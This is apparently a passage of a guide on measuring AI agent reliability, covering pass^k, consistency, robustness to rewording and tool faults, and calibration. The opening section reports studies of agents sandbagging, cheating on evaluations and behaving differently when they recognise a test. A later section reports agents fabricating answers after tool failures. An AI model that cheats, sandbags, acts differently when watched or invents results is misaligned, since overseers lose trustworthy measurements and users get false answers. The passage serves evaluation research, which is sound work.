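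An agent can recognise that it is being tested and still misjudge what the test measures. Forkast describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. In one test for sandbagging, when the model tried to work out what the evaluators wanted, it was completely wrong about what they were measuring in about 70% of cases. The ExploitGym agents made a similar error about their scorer. A wrong guess can distort the results as much as a right one, and the tester can't predict in which direction.

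This complicates the most encouraging result in the Dreadnode study. The severe warning explicitly described the puzzles as an evaluation that somebody was monitoring. The low rate of cheating that followed therefore doesn't show how agents behave when they don't expect an audit, which is what a shop that stops checking refunds needs to know.

Designers can make tests harder to recognise by removing obvious signs, such as customers called "Test User", round-number prices, and instructions that mention a score. They can also measure how recognising a test affects the agent's behaviour by running the same tasks with and without a sentence saying that this is a test. If the agent breaks more rules without the sentence, results from runs that look like tests overstate how well it follows rules. Equal rates are harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised the test both times. The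 shop can avoid this problem by having the agent handle real requests while an employee approves every refund, without telling the agent.

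## Repeating each task to measure consistency

If the tasks are sound, the grader is correct and there is no cheating, a benchmark can show that an agent completed a task once. The tester has to reset the environment and run the same task several more times to find out whether the agent would complete it again.

### pass@k and pass^k

Testers summarise repeated runs with two similarly named measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds. It suits code generation, where a programmer can try several candidate programs and keep one that works. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench because a service desk has to treat every customer correctly, and later successes don't help a customer who got the wrong refund.

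If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, then pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$ and pass^k is $p^k$. The tester doesn't know $p$, but can run the task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and estimate both measures:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ runs out of $n$. The estimate of pass^k is the share of those picks in which every run succeeded. The estimate of pass@k is one minus the share in which every run failed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 runs out of 10, and $k$ is 2. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, both runs succeeded in 28 and both failed in one, so the estimate is about 62% for pass^2 and 98% for pass@2.

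Raising the observed success rate to the power $k$ makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 3.1% chance of succeeding five times in a row, but if a tester runs it five times and computes $(c/5)^5$, the result will average 11%. The formula above is right on average, but it requires at least $k$ runs, so a tester can't estimate pass^8 from five runs.

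To calculate a benchmark's overall pass^k, the tester has to estimate pass^k for each task and then average the estimates. Averaging the tasks' success rates first would hide which tasks the agent fails more often.

### Three agents that score 80%

Suppose three agents each succeed in 80% of runs on 100 tasks. The steady agent always solves the same 80 tasks and never solves the other 20. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task in each run. The mixed agent always solves 60 tasks and solves the other 40 half the time.

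| Runs per task (k) | Steady: pass@k | Steady: pass^k | Erratic: pass@k | Erratic: pass^k | Mixed: pass@k | Mixed: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 96% | 64% | 90% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 99.8% | 41% | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| 8 | 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | 17% | 99.8% | 60% |

The three agents tie on a leaderboard that reports the success rate. The erratic agent is nearly perfect on pass@8, where the steady one comes last, but the steady agent leads by a wide margin on pass^8. Real agents tend to resemble the mixed one. The coding agent that averaged a 34.4% success rate in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues had a 15.5% chance of succeeding in all five attempts. A purely erratic agent with that average would have had a 0.5% chance, and a perfectly steady one 34.4%.

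The steady agent is the easiest of the three to deploy without supervision, although it doesn't make fewer mistakes. If the 100 tasks represented an online shop's 2,000 daily refund requests, each agent would get about 400 wrong. But the steady agent's mistakes would all involve the same kinds of request, so the shop could send those to an employee and let the agent handle the other 1,600 alone. With the erratic agent, any of the 2,000 could be wrong, so someone would have to check them all. The steady agent is also easier for developers to improve, because they can reproduce a failure, fix it and confirm the fix.

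Consistent failure is of little use to the shop unless it can recognise the troublesome requests when they arrive. Orders paid partly by voucher are easy to spot in the database, but if the agent always fails with sarcastic customers, the shop can't route their requests elsewhere. An agent that passes all eight runs of a task may also still fail it once in fifty runs (a later section covers how many runs are enough).

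For some jobs the erratic agent is the better choice. If thorough tests can tell good code from bad, an operator can let the erratic agent retry until its code passes. It succeeds within three tries 99.2% of the time, while the steady agent fails the same 20 tasks however often it tries. Without a reliable check, the operator can have the erratic agent draft an answer five times and take the majority answer, which is right about 94% of the time if the runs are independent. Both methods work only if a failed run has no consequences, so a refund agent could use them to draft a decision but not to send the refund.

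### What has to stay the same

Repeated runs measure consistency only if the conditions don't change. The database has to return to its starting state, and the agent mustn't find notes from earlier runs. The versions of the model, scaffold and tools should stay the same throughout.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero to limit randomness, but agents given identical input still varied between runs. They attribute the remaining variation to the hardware. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on how many other requests the server is processing. A tiny difference can change one word in an agent's output, which can lead to a different search, a different page and eventually a different outcome.

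A researcher comparing models has reason to remove as much randomness as possible, but a company deciding whether to deploy an agent should test it with the settings it will use in deployment, including the temperature. The test itself can also add variation. A simulated customer may phrase things differently each time, and a model judge may grade the same run differently. The tester can estimate how much variation the judge adds by grading a sample of runs twice.

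### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a score for consistency that didn't also reward accuracy. They start from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is $p(1-p)$. Variance is greatest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from one gives $1-4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$. With $T$ tasks and an observed success rate $\hat p_t$ on task $t$, outcome consistency is

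$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2\hat p_1-1)^2 + (2\hat p_2-1)^2 + \cdots + (2\hat p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

An agent that approves a refund in three of five runs and refuses it in the other two, with the same customer and policy, scores 0.04 for consistency on that task. Rabanser and colleagues use a similar airline refund to explain why consistency matters. Customers in identical circumstances would get different treatment, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to lawsuits.

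An agent that always fails has a success rate of 0 and scores $(0-1)^2 = 1$, the same as an agent that always succeeds. The steady agent therefore scores 1 despite its 20 failures. The erratic agent scores 0.36, as would an agent that succeeded at each task 20% of the time.

With few runs, the score is also too high. The expected value with $K$ runs per task is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2\hat p-1)^2\big] = (2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

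An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures. The erratic agent would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. A tester can remove this bias by replacing a score $C$ with $(KC-1)/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of runs. Without the correction, scores from studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable.

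After the correction, outcome consistency is exactly $1-4(\text{pass}^1-\text{pass}^2)$, where pass^1 is the ordinary success rate, so it adds no information about the agent beyond those two figures. It can also fall when an agent improves. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, while its pass^2 rises from 0 to 25%. For decisions about unsupervised use, pass^k is the better main figure to report. A count of how many tasks the agent always, sometimes and never solves is better still, because readers can see which kind of inconsistency they are dealing with.

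### Different paths and different costs

Two runs can end in the same correct refund after different actions. Rabanser and colleagues measure this as trajectory consistency, in two ways.

One compares how often each type of action occurs. Each run becomes a list of proportions, such as one quarter lookups and three quarters messages. The difference between two runs, with proportions $P$ and $Q$, is their Jensen–Shannon divergence. This averages how far each set of proportions lies from the midpoint $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

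$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac12\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

One way to compare two runs is by the proportion of each type of action they contain. The difference is 0 when the proportions match and 1 when the runs have no type of action in common. The other way compares the order of the actions. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. In both cases, the consistency score is one minus the average difference over all pairs of runs.

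Suppose the refund agent normally looks up the order, checks the policy, asks the customer to confirm, and sends the money. In one run it checks the policy before looking up the order. The actions are the same, so the score for types is 1, but two of the four positions differ, so the score for order is 0.5. In another run it doesn't ask for confirmation. That is one deletion out of four, so the score for order is 0.75, and the score for types is about 0.86. The harmless swap therefore gets a lower score for order than the missing safeguard. An auditor who cares about confirmation should check for it directly, and use trajectory consistency only to find runs worth reading.

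Resource consistency measures how much the cost of a run varies. For each kind of resource, such as money, time or tool calls, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They average these ratios and convert the result to a score between 0 and 1:

$$C_{\text{res}} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{\sigma_r}{\mu_r}\Big)$$

Their example is a data analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request. Those two runs would score about 0.40. If the variation were 10% of the mean, the score would be 0.90. The measure covers only successful runs so that unusual failures don't distort it. But an agent that repeats the same search until its budget runs out is one of the most expensive failures an operator has to plan for, so the results should also include the cost of failed runs.

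The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcome, trajectory and resources, and makes up a third of the overall reliability score, so outcome consistency counts for one ninth of overall reliability. If the steady and erratic agents were otherwise equal, the steady one would score only 0.07 higher in overall reliability, even though it can work alone on four fifths of the tasks and the erratic one can't be trusted with any. This is another reason to look at the separate results before the total.

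### Results for fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues had 15 models attempt each τ-bench and GAIA task five times. They miscalculated outcome consistency in an early preprint, so figures cited from it may be wrong. The version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning corrects the mistake.

In the corrected version, outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents often failed tasks they had shown they could solve, which left a clear gap between pass@k and pass^k. Newer models from the leading companies were not reliably more consistent on both benchmarks, although calibration and safety improved noticeably over the same period. Rabanser and colleagues infer that consistency is either harder to improve or not yet something developers train for, but this is a guess because the companies keep their training methods secret.

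Agents were much more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. The researchers conclude that agents choose actions fairly well but plan inconsistently. However, the two scores aren't directly comparable, because they use different scales and the order score responds to changes that the other ignores. Costs varied a great deal from run to run, especially on GAIA, and for most models they became less predictable as questions got harder. Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on the hard questions.

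Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in several ways. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that the metric rewards consistent failure. A small model that fails the hard tasks every time gets the highest consistency score on them, while a larger model that solves them half the time gets the lowest. The results on GAIA's three difficulty levels fit this explanation. For most models, consistency rose or fell steadily from easy to hard questions, rather than being lowest at medium difficulty. It would rise for a weak model that reliably fails the hardest questions and fall for a strong one that sometimes solves them. Comparing pass^5 for small and large models would help show which explanation is right.

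### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google released *Humanity's First Exam*, a much larger test of repeated success. They tested 18 models from leading companies on questions that most people can answer easily. The models answered each question in a single turn without tools, so they were not acting as agents. The researchers chose this design so that the results would reflect the model and not the software around it.

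They began by collecting popular social media posts showing new models making silly mistakes. From these and other sources, they assembled 500 trial questions and sorted them into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects, following an instruction to avoid something, and simple arithmetic. They then wrote new questions, called seeds. Each seed had to test a single skill, and a reviewer had to agree that it was simple to explain, that ordinary people could solve it, and that failure by a leading model would seem absurd. At least one error also had to occur when five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) tried the seed four times each in May and June 2026.

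This produced 321 seeds. The finished exam has 136 families of four questions, 544 in all, covering 20 of the skills. Each family contains one seed and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One published question requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them (the answer is four). Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

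The main measure, family pass^4, requires 16 correct answers: four attempts at each of the four questions in a family, with no mistakes. According to Faisal, the researchers sampled each question six times. If a model answered question $j$ correctly $c_j$ times out of six, the earlier formula gives the chance of a clean sweep as

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

One wrong answer among the 24 samples reduces this from 1 to 1/3.

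On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. All five also scored 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model can solve a family at least once, but they averaged 85.8% on the stricter family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on family pass^4. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Even the weakest model could solve nearly every family at least once, so family pass@4 alone would hardly have distinguished between the models. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap, and it ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

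The best models were more consistent than their single-try scores suggest. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of answering correctly each time, it would get 16 in a row right about 70% of the time. It managed 92.4%, so its errors must have clustered in a few families of questions. This clustering helps users who can identify the kind of question involved.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers on the exam. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. This share is high partly because 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Even after allowing for that, models were at least about twice as likely to answer a question wrongly if it had an image. Letting models reason for longer helped much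 less with pictures than with text and symbols. A refund agent would therefore avoid most of these errors if it only read messages and order records, but not if it also had to judge photographs of damaged goods.

The scores do not estimate how often models fail at everyday questions. The researchers kept a seed only if at least one of their five models had already failed on it, so the easiest questions are missing. A model that gives wrong answers half the time on 1% of the questions people ask, and is always right on the rest, would fail 0.5% of the time in ordinary use but 50% of the time on an exam made up of that 1%. The choice of screening models may also have affected the ranking. Two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the seeds may be somewhat harder for later Google and Anthropic models if those share their predecessors' weaknesses.

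The exam also doesn't show that people would do better. At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly would get a whole family right only about a fifth of the time. People's mistakes are probably not independent either, so the real figure may well be higher.

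Family pass^4 also combines consistency with robustness to rewording. A model that always answers three of a family's questions correctly and always gets the fourth wrong is perfectly consistent, but it receives no credit for the family. Determining whether failures come from repetition or rewording also requires pass^4 for the individual questions.

### Does capability make reliability redundant?

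Rabanser and colleagues concede that measuring reliability separately from capability would be redundant for an agent that never fails, just as a perfectly accurate classifier can't be unfair to any group. They expect agents to stay far from perfect on realistic work, because researchers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve.

For a given average success rate $p$, pass^k must fall between $p^k$ and $p$. It equals $p$ when the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, and $p^k$ when the agent has the same chance of success on every task.

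| Success rate | Range of pass^8 | Range of pass^1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% to 80% | 0% to 80% |
| 99% | 92% to 99% | 0% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% to 99.9% | 37% to 99.9% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% to 99.999% | 99.0% to 99.999% |

Consistency hardly matters for an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time and repeats each kind of job only eight times. At the same success rate, it does matter for an online shop that handles 1,400 ordinary returns a day. One agent might always mishandle one kind of return in a thousand, while another might mishandle one return in a thousand at random. The shop can find and fix the first agent's problem, but the second agent's failures could occur on any return. As a rule of thumb, consistency stops mattering when the number of repetitions multiplied by the failure rate is well below one.

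Current agents aren't close to that on demanding work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The objection has more force on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* partly supports it, because GPT-6.2 Astra had both the highest single-try success rate and the highest family pass^4. Improving a model's capability may well be the most effective way to make it consistent. A buyer would still have to measure pass^k to know whether that had happened, because models that succeeded on 96% to 98% of single tries had family pass^4 scores as low as 80.5%.

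### When variety is useful

Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ten ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and add that a coding agent that explores several approaches may cope better with unexpected obstacles than one that follows a fixed routine. Training an agent to be consistent could also make it less likely to discover new strategies. They respond that users can reweight or omit any measure that conflicts with their purpose.

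This exemption is reasonable for trajectory consistency but rarely necessary for pass^k. If success means ten usable ideas, a brainstorming tool can produce different ideas in every run and succeed every time. A refund agent can vary its wording and check the policy before or after looking up the order, as long as the customer gets the right amount. The designer has to decide which differences matter and write the grader accordingly. This should happen before the runs, because a developer who can drop a measure after seeing the results will be tempted to excuse unwelcome inconsistency as creativity.

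## Varying the wording, tools and environment

An agent that completes a refund eight times out of eight may still fail when the customer words the request differently, or when the payment system times out. A robustness test looks for failures like these. The tester runs the agent on a set of tasks to get a baseline, changes one condition that shouldn't matter, runs the same tasks again and compares the results. If two conditions changed at once, the tester couldn't tell which one had caused any new failures.

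Rabanser and colleagues made three kinds of change. To vary the wording, they had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task in the style of casual typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. To simulate faults, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of triggering one, most often a timeout or a server error. To vary the environment, they changed names and formats but kept the facts. In the airline tasks, for example, `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. If $p_0$ is the success rate at baseline and $p_1$ the rate after the change, the robustness score is

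$$R = \min\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0},\; 1\right)$$

Most of the 15 models scored close to 1 for coping with faults and with changes to the environment, but they differed much more in how well they coped with paraphrases. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on reworded airline tasks, but several lost a lot on reworded GAIA questions. The narrower range of actions in the airline tasks may again explain the difference. The wording and environment tests overlap on GAIA, because the environment test changed the questions too, for instance by putting them in lower case and adding "Please" and "Thank you".

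### Counting the tasks lost and gained

Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks at baseline and 72 after a change. Its score is 0.9, but at least two quite different results could lie behind that figure:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Solved both times | 72 | 64 |
| Lost after the change | 8 | 16 |
| Gained after the change | 0 | 8 |
| Failed both times | 20 | 12 |

Suppose that after a change, 8 tasks stop working for one agent and none start working, while for a second agent 16 stop and 8 start. The first result is better evidence that the change did harm. If a change has no effect, a task that switches is equally likely to switch in either direction. A split as uneven as 8–0 would then occur less than 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 16–8 about 15% of the time. Testers can make this comparison only if they keep each task's results from before and after the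 change.

Capping the score at 1 also biases it downward, because good luck can't raise it above 1 to offset bad luck. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and a change doesn't affect that chance, its score would still average about 0.97 with one run per task in each condition. A small shortfall from 1 is therefore weak evidence that a change hurt the agent.

If the tester reran the same agent with nothing changed, it would fail about 16 tasks it had passed and pass about 16 it had failed. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured this kind of variation for six models on 24 tasks. Two fault-free runs left the environment in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A single timeout made no clear difference to that figure, but removing a tool lowered it to 39.9%. A tester who assumed that fault-free runs always agree would have mistaken ordinary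 randomness for an effect of the timeouts.

The baseline needs repeated runs as much as the changed condition does. If each is run five times, a drop from five successes to none on a task deserves a close look, but a drop from three to two probably doesn't.

### Were the faults too mild?

Rabanser and colleagues say that their changes represent only a small part of what agents meet in practice. Their faults may also have reached the agents less often than the 20% figure suggests. In the pseudocode they published, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, before the agent sees any error. If the experiments ran this way, the share of calls that showed the agent a fault was

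$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$$

An agent that made ten calls would then have encountered a fault in about one run in five. Nine out of ten faults were explicit errors, such as timeouts, and only the remaining tenth returned incomplete, malformed or empty data.

Kraishan's results suggest that the type of fault matters. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. An instruction to check each result didn't help.

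In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases, and injected nine types of fault to see how the agents responded. When a tool denied access, the agents admitted failure in 78.1% of runs and made up an answer in 15.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they gave a false answer in 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

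Larger losses also appear when faults are frequent but recoverable. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 1,106 tasks with faults such as outdated documentation, dropped arguments and contradictory sources. Every task could still be solved in at least one way. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored 35 to 50 percentage points lower than they did with working tools. When agents that had failed were told what was wrong with the tools, they recovered most of the loss. Ten more rounds without that explanation recovered only 3.5 to 11.5 points, so the agents' main difficulty was working out what had gone wrong.

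None of these three studies tested the strongest models available now, which may do better. Still, their results make it hard to conclude from scores near 1 that agents withstand tool faults in general. It is safer to conclude that agents withstand occasional faults that come with an error message. A refund agent, for example, also needs tests in which the order database returns only three of a customer's five orders, or last week's voucher balance, without an error message.

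Some faults give the agent no fair chance to notice them. For *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) altered the tools in τ-bench so that, for example, one reports that it has changed a booking when it hasn't. An agent that passes this on to the customer is wrong, but it has ignored evidence only if it had already seen the unchanged booking. In 27 of the 44 runs where an agent relied on false information and evidence against it appeared at some point, that evidence appeared only after the agent had first used the information. In a refund test, the agent should therefore be able to look up the payment, and the tester should record whether it did so before telling the customer that the money was on its way.

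The tester also has to check that each fault took effect, because otherwise an agent can look robust without having faced a problem. Kaynar and colleagues planned a fault in 2,100 runs, but in 118 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. The partial-data fault was triggered in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for instance because the tool had only one row to return.

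Faults and unusual wording can also occur together. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combined several levels of rewording and faults with repeated runs, which can show whether an agent that handles each change alone fails when both occur. The experiment had only 20 tasks and two older models, so the design is more useful than the results.

### Comparing outcomes and actions across variants

A success rate treats each run separately. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) instead compares runs in pairs, using the original task and several variants that are supposed to mean the same thing.

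For outcomes, Raj and colleagues calculate the share of pairs that agree. If an agent passes the original and two variants but fails a third, three of the six possible pairs agree, and the score is 0.5. An agent that always fails scores 1, as it does on other measures of consistency. The researchers then test whether the true score could be 1. A single disagreement already rules that out, and randomness alone can cause a disagreement, so a significant result doesn't show that the variants had any effect.

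Their comparison of action sequences handles randomness better. It uses a measure of similarity between two runs, from 0 to 1, and takes three averages: between pairs of runs on the original ($\bar k_{\text{orig}}$), between pairs of runs on variants ($\bar k_{\text{var}}$), and between one run of each kind ($\bar k_{\text{cross}}$). The difference is

$$D = \bar k_{\text{orig}} + \bar k_{\text{var}} - 2\,\bar k_{\text{cross}}$$

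If all three averages are 0.7, $D$ is 0, and the agent varies from run to run but no more across variants than within them. If only the cross-average drops to 0.5, $D$ is 0.4, and the variants have changed how the agent works.

Raj and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini in the Codex scaffold and Kimi K2 in OpenHands on coding, data and function-calling tasks. When only the wording changed, outcomes agreed in roughly 75% to 90% of pairs. Changes to the tools and formats hurt performance more. When the agent had to fetch a software bug's description from an issue tracker instead of reading it in its instructions, Kimi K2's success rate was 25.3%, with a wide margin of error. It still chose similar types of action but took them in a different order. When the agent had to write its answers in XML instead of JSON, a more common data format, Kimi K2 succeeded in 0.1% of cases. It omitted brackets and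 wrote tags that didn't match, although the same function calls worked in JSON.

This is the reverse of what Rabanser and colleagues found, but the two results don't really conflict, because renaming a field is a much smaller change than moving the instructions to another system. Whether wording or tools cause more failures depends on how much the tester changes each, so a benchmark should report a score for every specific change and not just one for "environment". The XML result also shows that a very low score can be easy to fix, since a developer could let Kimi K2 write JSON and convert it with a short program.

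### How much one prompt format can matter

Testers also make choices that they often don't think of as test conditions, such as whether to put solved examples in the prompt. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), Li and Ni compared 15 open models on multiple-choice questions, with either no examples or two in the prompt. For each setting, they averaged over 16 combinations of instruction wording and answer order.

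On a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 percentage points higher than Qwen2-1.5B when the prompt contained no examples, but 16.6 points lower when it contained two. Much of that drop came from how the examples were formatted. When Li and Ni presented them as earlier turns in a chat instead of placing them directly before the question, Llama's accuracy rose from 67% to 89%.

Such reversals occurred in only 16 of 270 pairs of models across four benchmarks, and 15 of those involved Llama-3.2-3B. In 221 pairs, the same model clearly won in both settings. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and answered single questions without tools, so the size of the effect may be different for current agents.

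Li and Ni average over interchangeable conditions and report a separate result for any condition that a user would choose or name, a rule that is useful for agents too. If they had averaged their two settings, one model would have scored higher overall in 15 of the 16 reversed pairs, although neither model was better in both settings. For the refund desk, a tester can average over customers' wordings, because the shop doesn't control them. The shop does choose the format of its instructions and the version of its payment software, so each format and version needs its own result.

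### Variants that test the wrong thing

A paraphrase can change the task. Raj and colleagues used a function-calling task that requires the colour codes of navy, purple and maroon, and a variant that replaces maroon with burgundy. Another variant changes "When was the Declaration of Independence signed?" to a question about the time of the signing. In both cases, an agent passed the original and failed the variant, and the result counted against its consistency.

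Paraphrases can also make a task easier or change the request. Rabanser and colleagues use a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of GPT-4o's paraphrases names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work them out. Another example, from a stronger setting than the one used for their main results, changes "3 checked bags" to three bags that the customer will have "with me", so an agent that books no checked bags has arguably done what the customer asked.

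The checks for new tasks also work for variants if the person who solves the variant hasn't seen the original. When a test includes a fault, the tester should also run the intended workaround. Tian and colleagues automated this check, and nearly 9% of their 1,250 candidate tasks failed it.

A variant can keep the meaning and still be unlike anything a customer would write. Raj and colleagues flipped characters at random, which turned "trailing" into "trailinlg" and damaged web addresses and code inside the bug reports. People make typing errors, but they usually paste code, so it rarely contains such errors. Raj and colleagues advise copying the conditions of actual use. The shop could take twenty customers' messages that ask for the same kind of refund, replace the names and order numbers, and use those as its paraphrases. It would also learn how common each style is, which it couldn't learn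 by asking a language model to imitate customers.

A fixed set of variants loses its value once developers can train on it. An agent trained on five published paraphrases of a task may do well on all of them and fail on a sixth.

### Generating tasks from templates

Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate their tasks, which also makes published answers less useful to an agent. A template for the refund desk might be a return request with blanks for the product, purchase date and payment method. With 20 products, 10 purchase dates, 3 payment methods and 8 wordings, one template gives 4,800 requests. *Humanity's First Exam*, by comparison, has four versions of each question. The program that fills in the template can also rename database fields, change date formats or set how often a tool fails.

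The generator should start from a recorded random seed, a number that determines all its choices. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) works this way, so a tester can replay exactly the same faults on a second agent or on a repaired one. A new seed gives fresh tasks for the next release.

A set of 4,800 requests is far from 4,800 independent tests, though, because an agent that misunderstands the rule for vouchers will fail every voucher request the template produces. The most informative values are those near the limits of the policy, such as a return on the last permitted day and another one day later. Templates also contain only the difficulties that their designer thought of, so the benchmark should keep a set of real requests to catch others.

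### Testing again after a change

A robustness test measures one version of the agent in one version of its environment. The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, scaffold, instructions, tools, data format or refund policy. It should also test on a schedule, because a provider may replace a model without changing its name, as one hosting company did with DeepSeek R1.

An update can raise an agent's average score and still make it fail tasks it used to solve. Suppose the old agent solved 470 of 500 tasks in every run and the new one solves 475. The new agent may have gained 17 tasks and lost 12. If employees had stopped checking those 12 kinds of request because the old agent always got them right, the shop is worse off than it would appear from the totals. The paired comparison identifies the 12 tasks, so the shop can send such requests to an employee until the developers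 fix the agent.

If the score falls on both old and newly generated tasks, the agent or its environment has probably got worse. If it falls only on the new tasks, they may be harder, or the developers may have tuned the agent to the old ones. Running the previous version of the agent on the new tasks helps to show which, so the shop should keep that version available for as long as its provider allows.

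## Measuring whether failures are foreseen and how much harm they do

Even an agent that does well on every test so far will sometimes fail. Whether it can work without review depends on whether anyone can predict which runs will fail, and on how much damage those failures do. Failures are dangerous when they are both unexpected and expensive. If the online shop's refund agent recognises a doubtful request, it can pass it to an employee before any money moves. The shop can also tolerate harmless mistakes, such as a misspelt name in a message.

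### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A tester can measure whether an agent can foresee its failures by asking it how likely it is to succeed and comparing its answers with the results. Rabanser and colleagues score this ability in three ways.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. The tester sorts the runs into $B$ groups by confidence, then compares each group's average confidence $\bar c_b$ with its success rate $\bar y_b$. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of runs $n_b$ in each group out of $N$ in total:

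$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar c_b \rvert$$

Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to runs that succeed than to runs that fail. The usual measure is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 means that every success ranks above every failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. (The formula printed by Rabanser and colleagues gives no credit for ties. This matters because agents often give the same few numbers again and again.)

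The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better:

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence after every run and succeeds in 80 runs out of 100. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which runs to check because it is the same for all of them. Each success adds $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ to the sum of squared errors and each failure adds $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so the average is 0.16 and the agent's score is $1 - 0.16 = 0.84$.

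Now suppose a second agent with the same success rate says "60%" whenever it has succeeded and "50%" whenever it has failed.

| | Always says 80% | Says 60% or 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration (1 − ECE) | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier-based score | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The shop would much prefer the second agent, because an employee who checked only the runs marked "50%" would see every mistake. But the first agent has the higher Brier-based score, which is the only one of the three that counts towards overall reliability.

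The Brier-based score also rises with accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures independent of accuracy. An agent that always states its true success rate $p$ as its confidence does not distinguish its successes from its failures. Its score is $1 - p(1-p)$, which is 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.99 if it succeeds 99% of the time.

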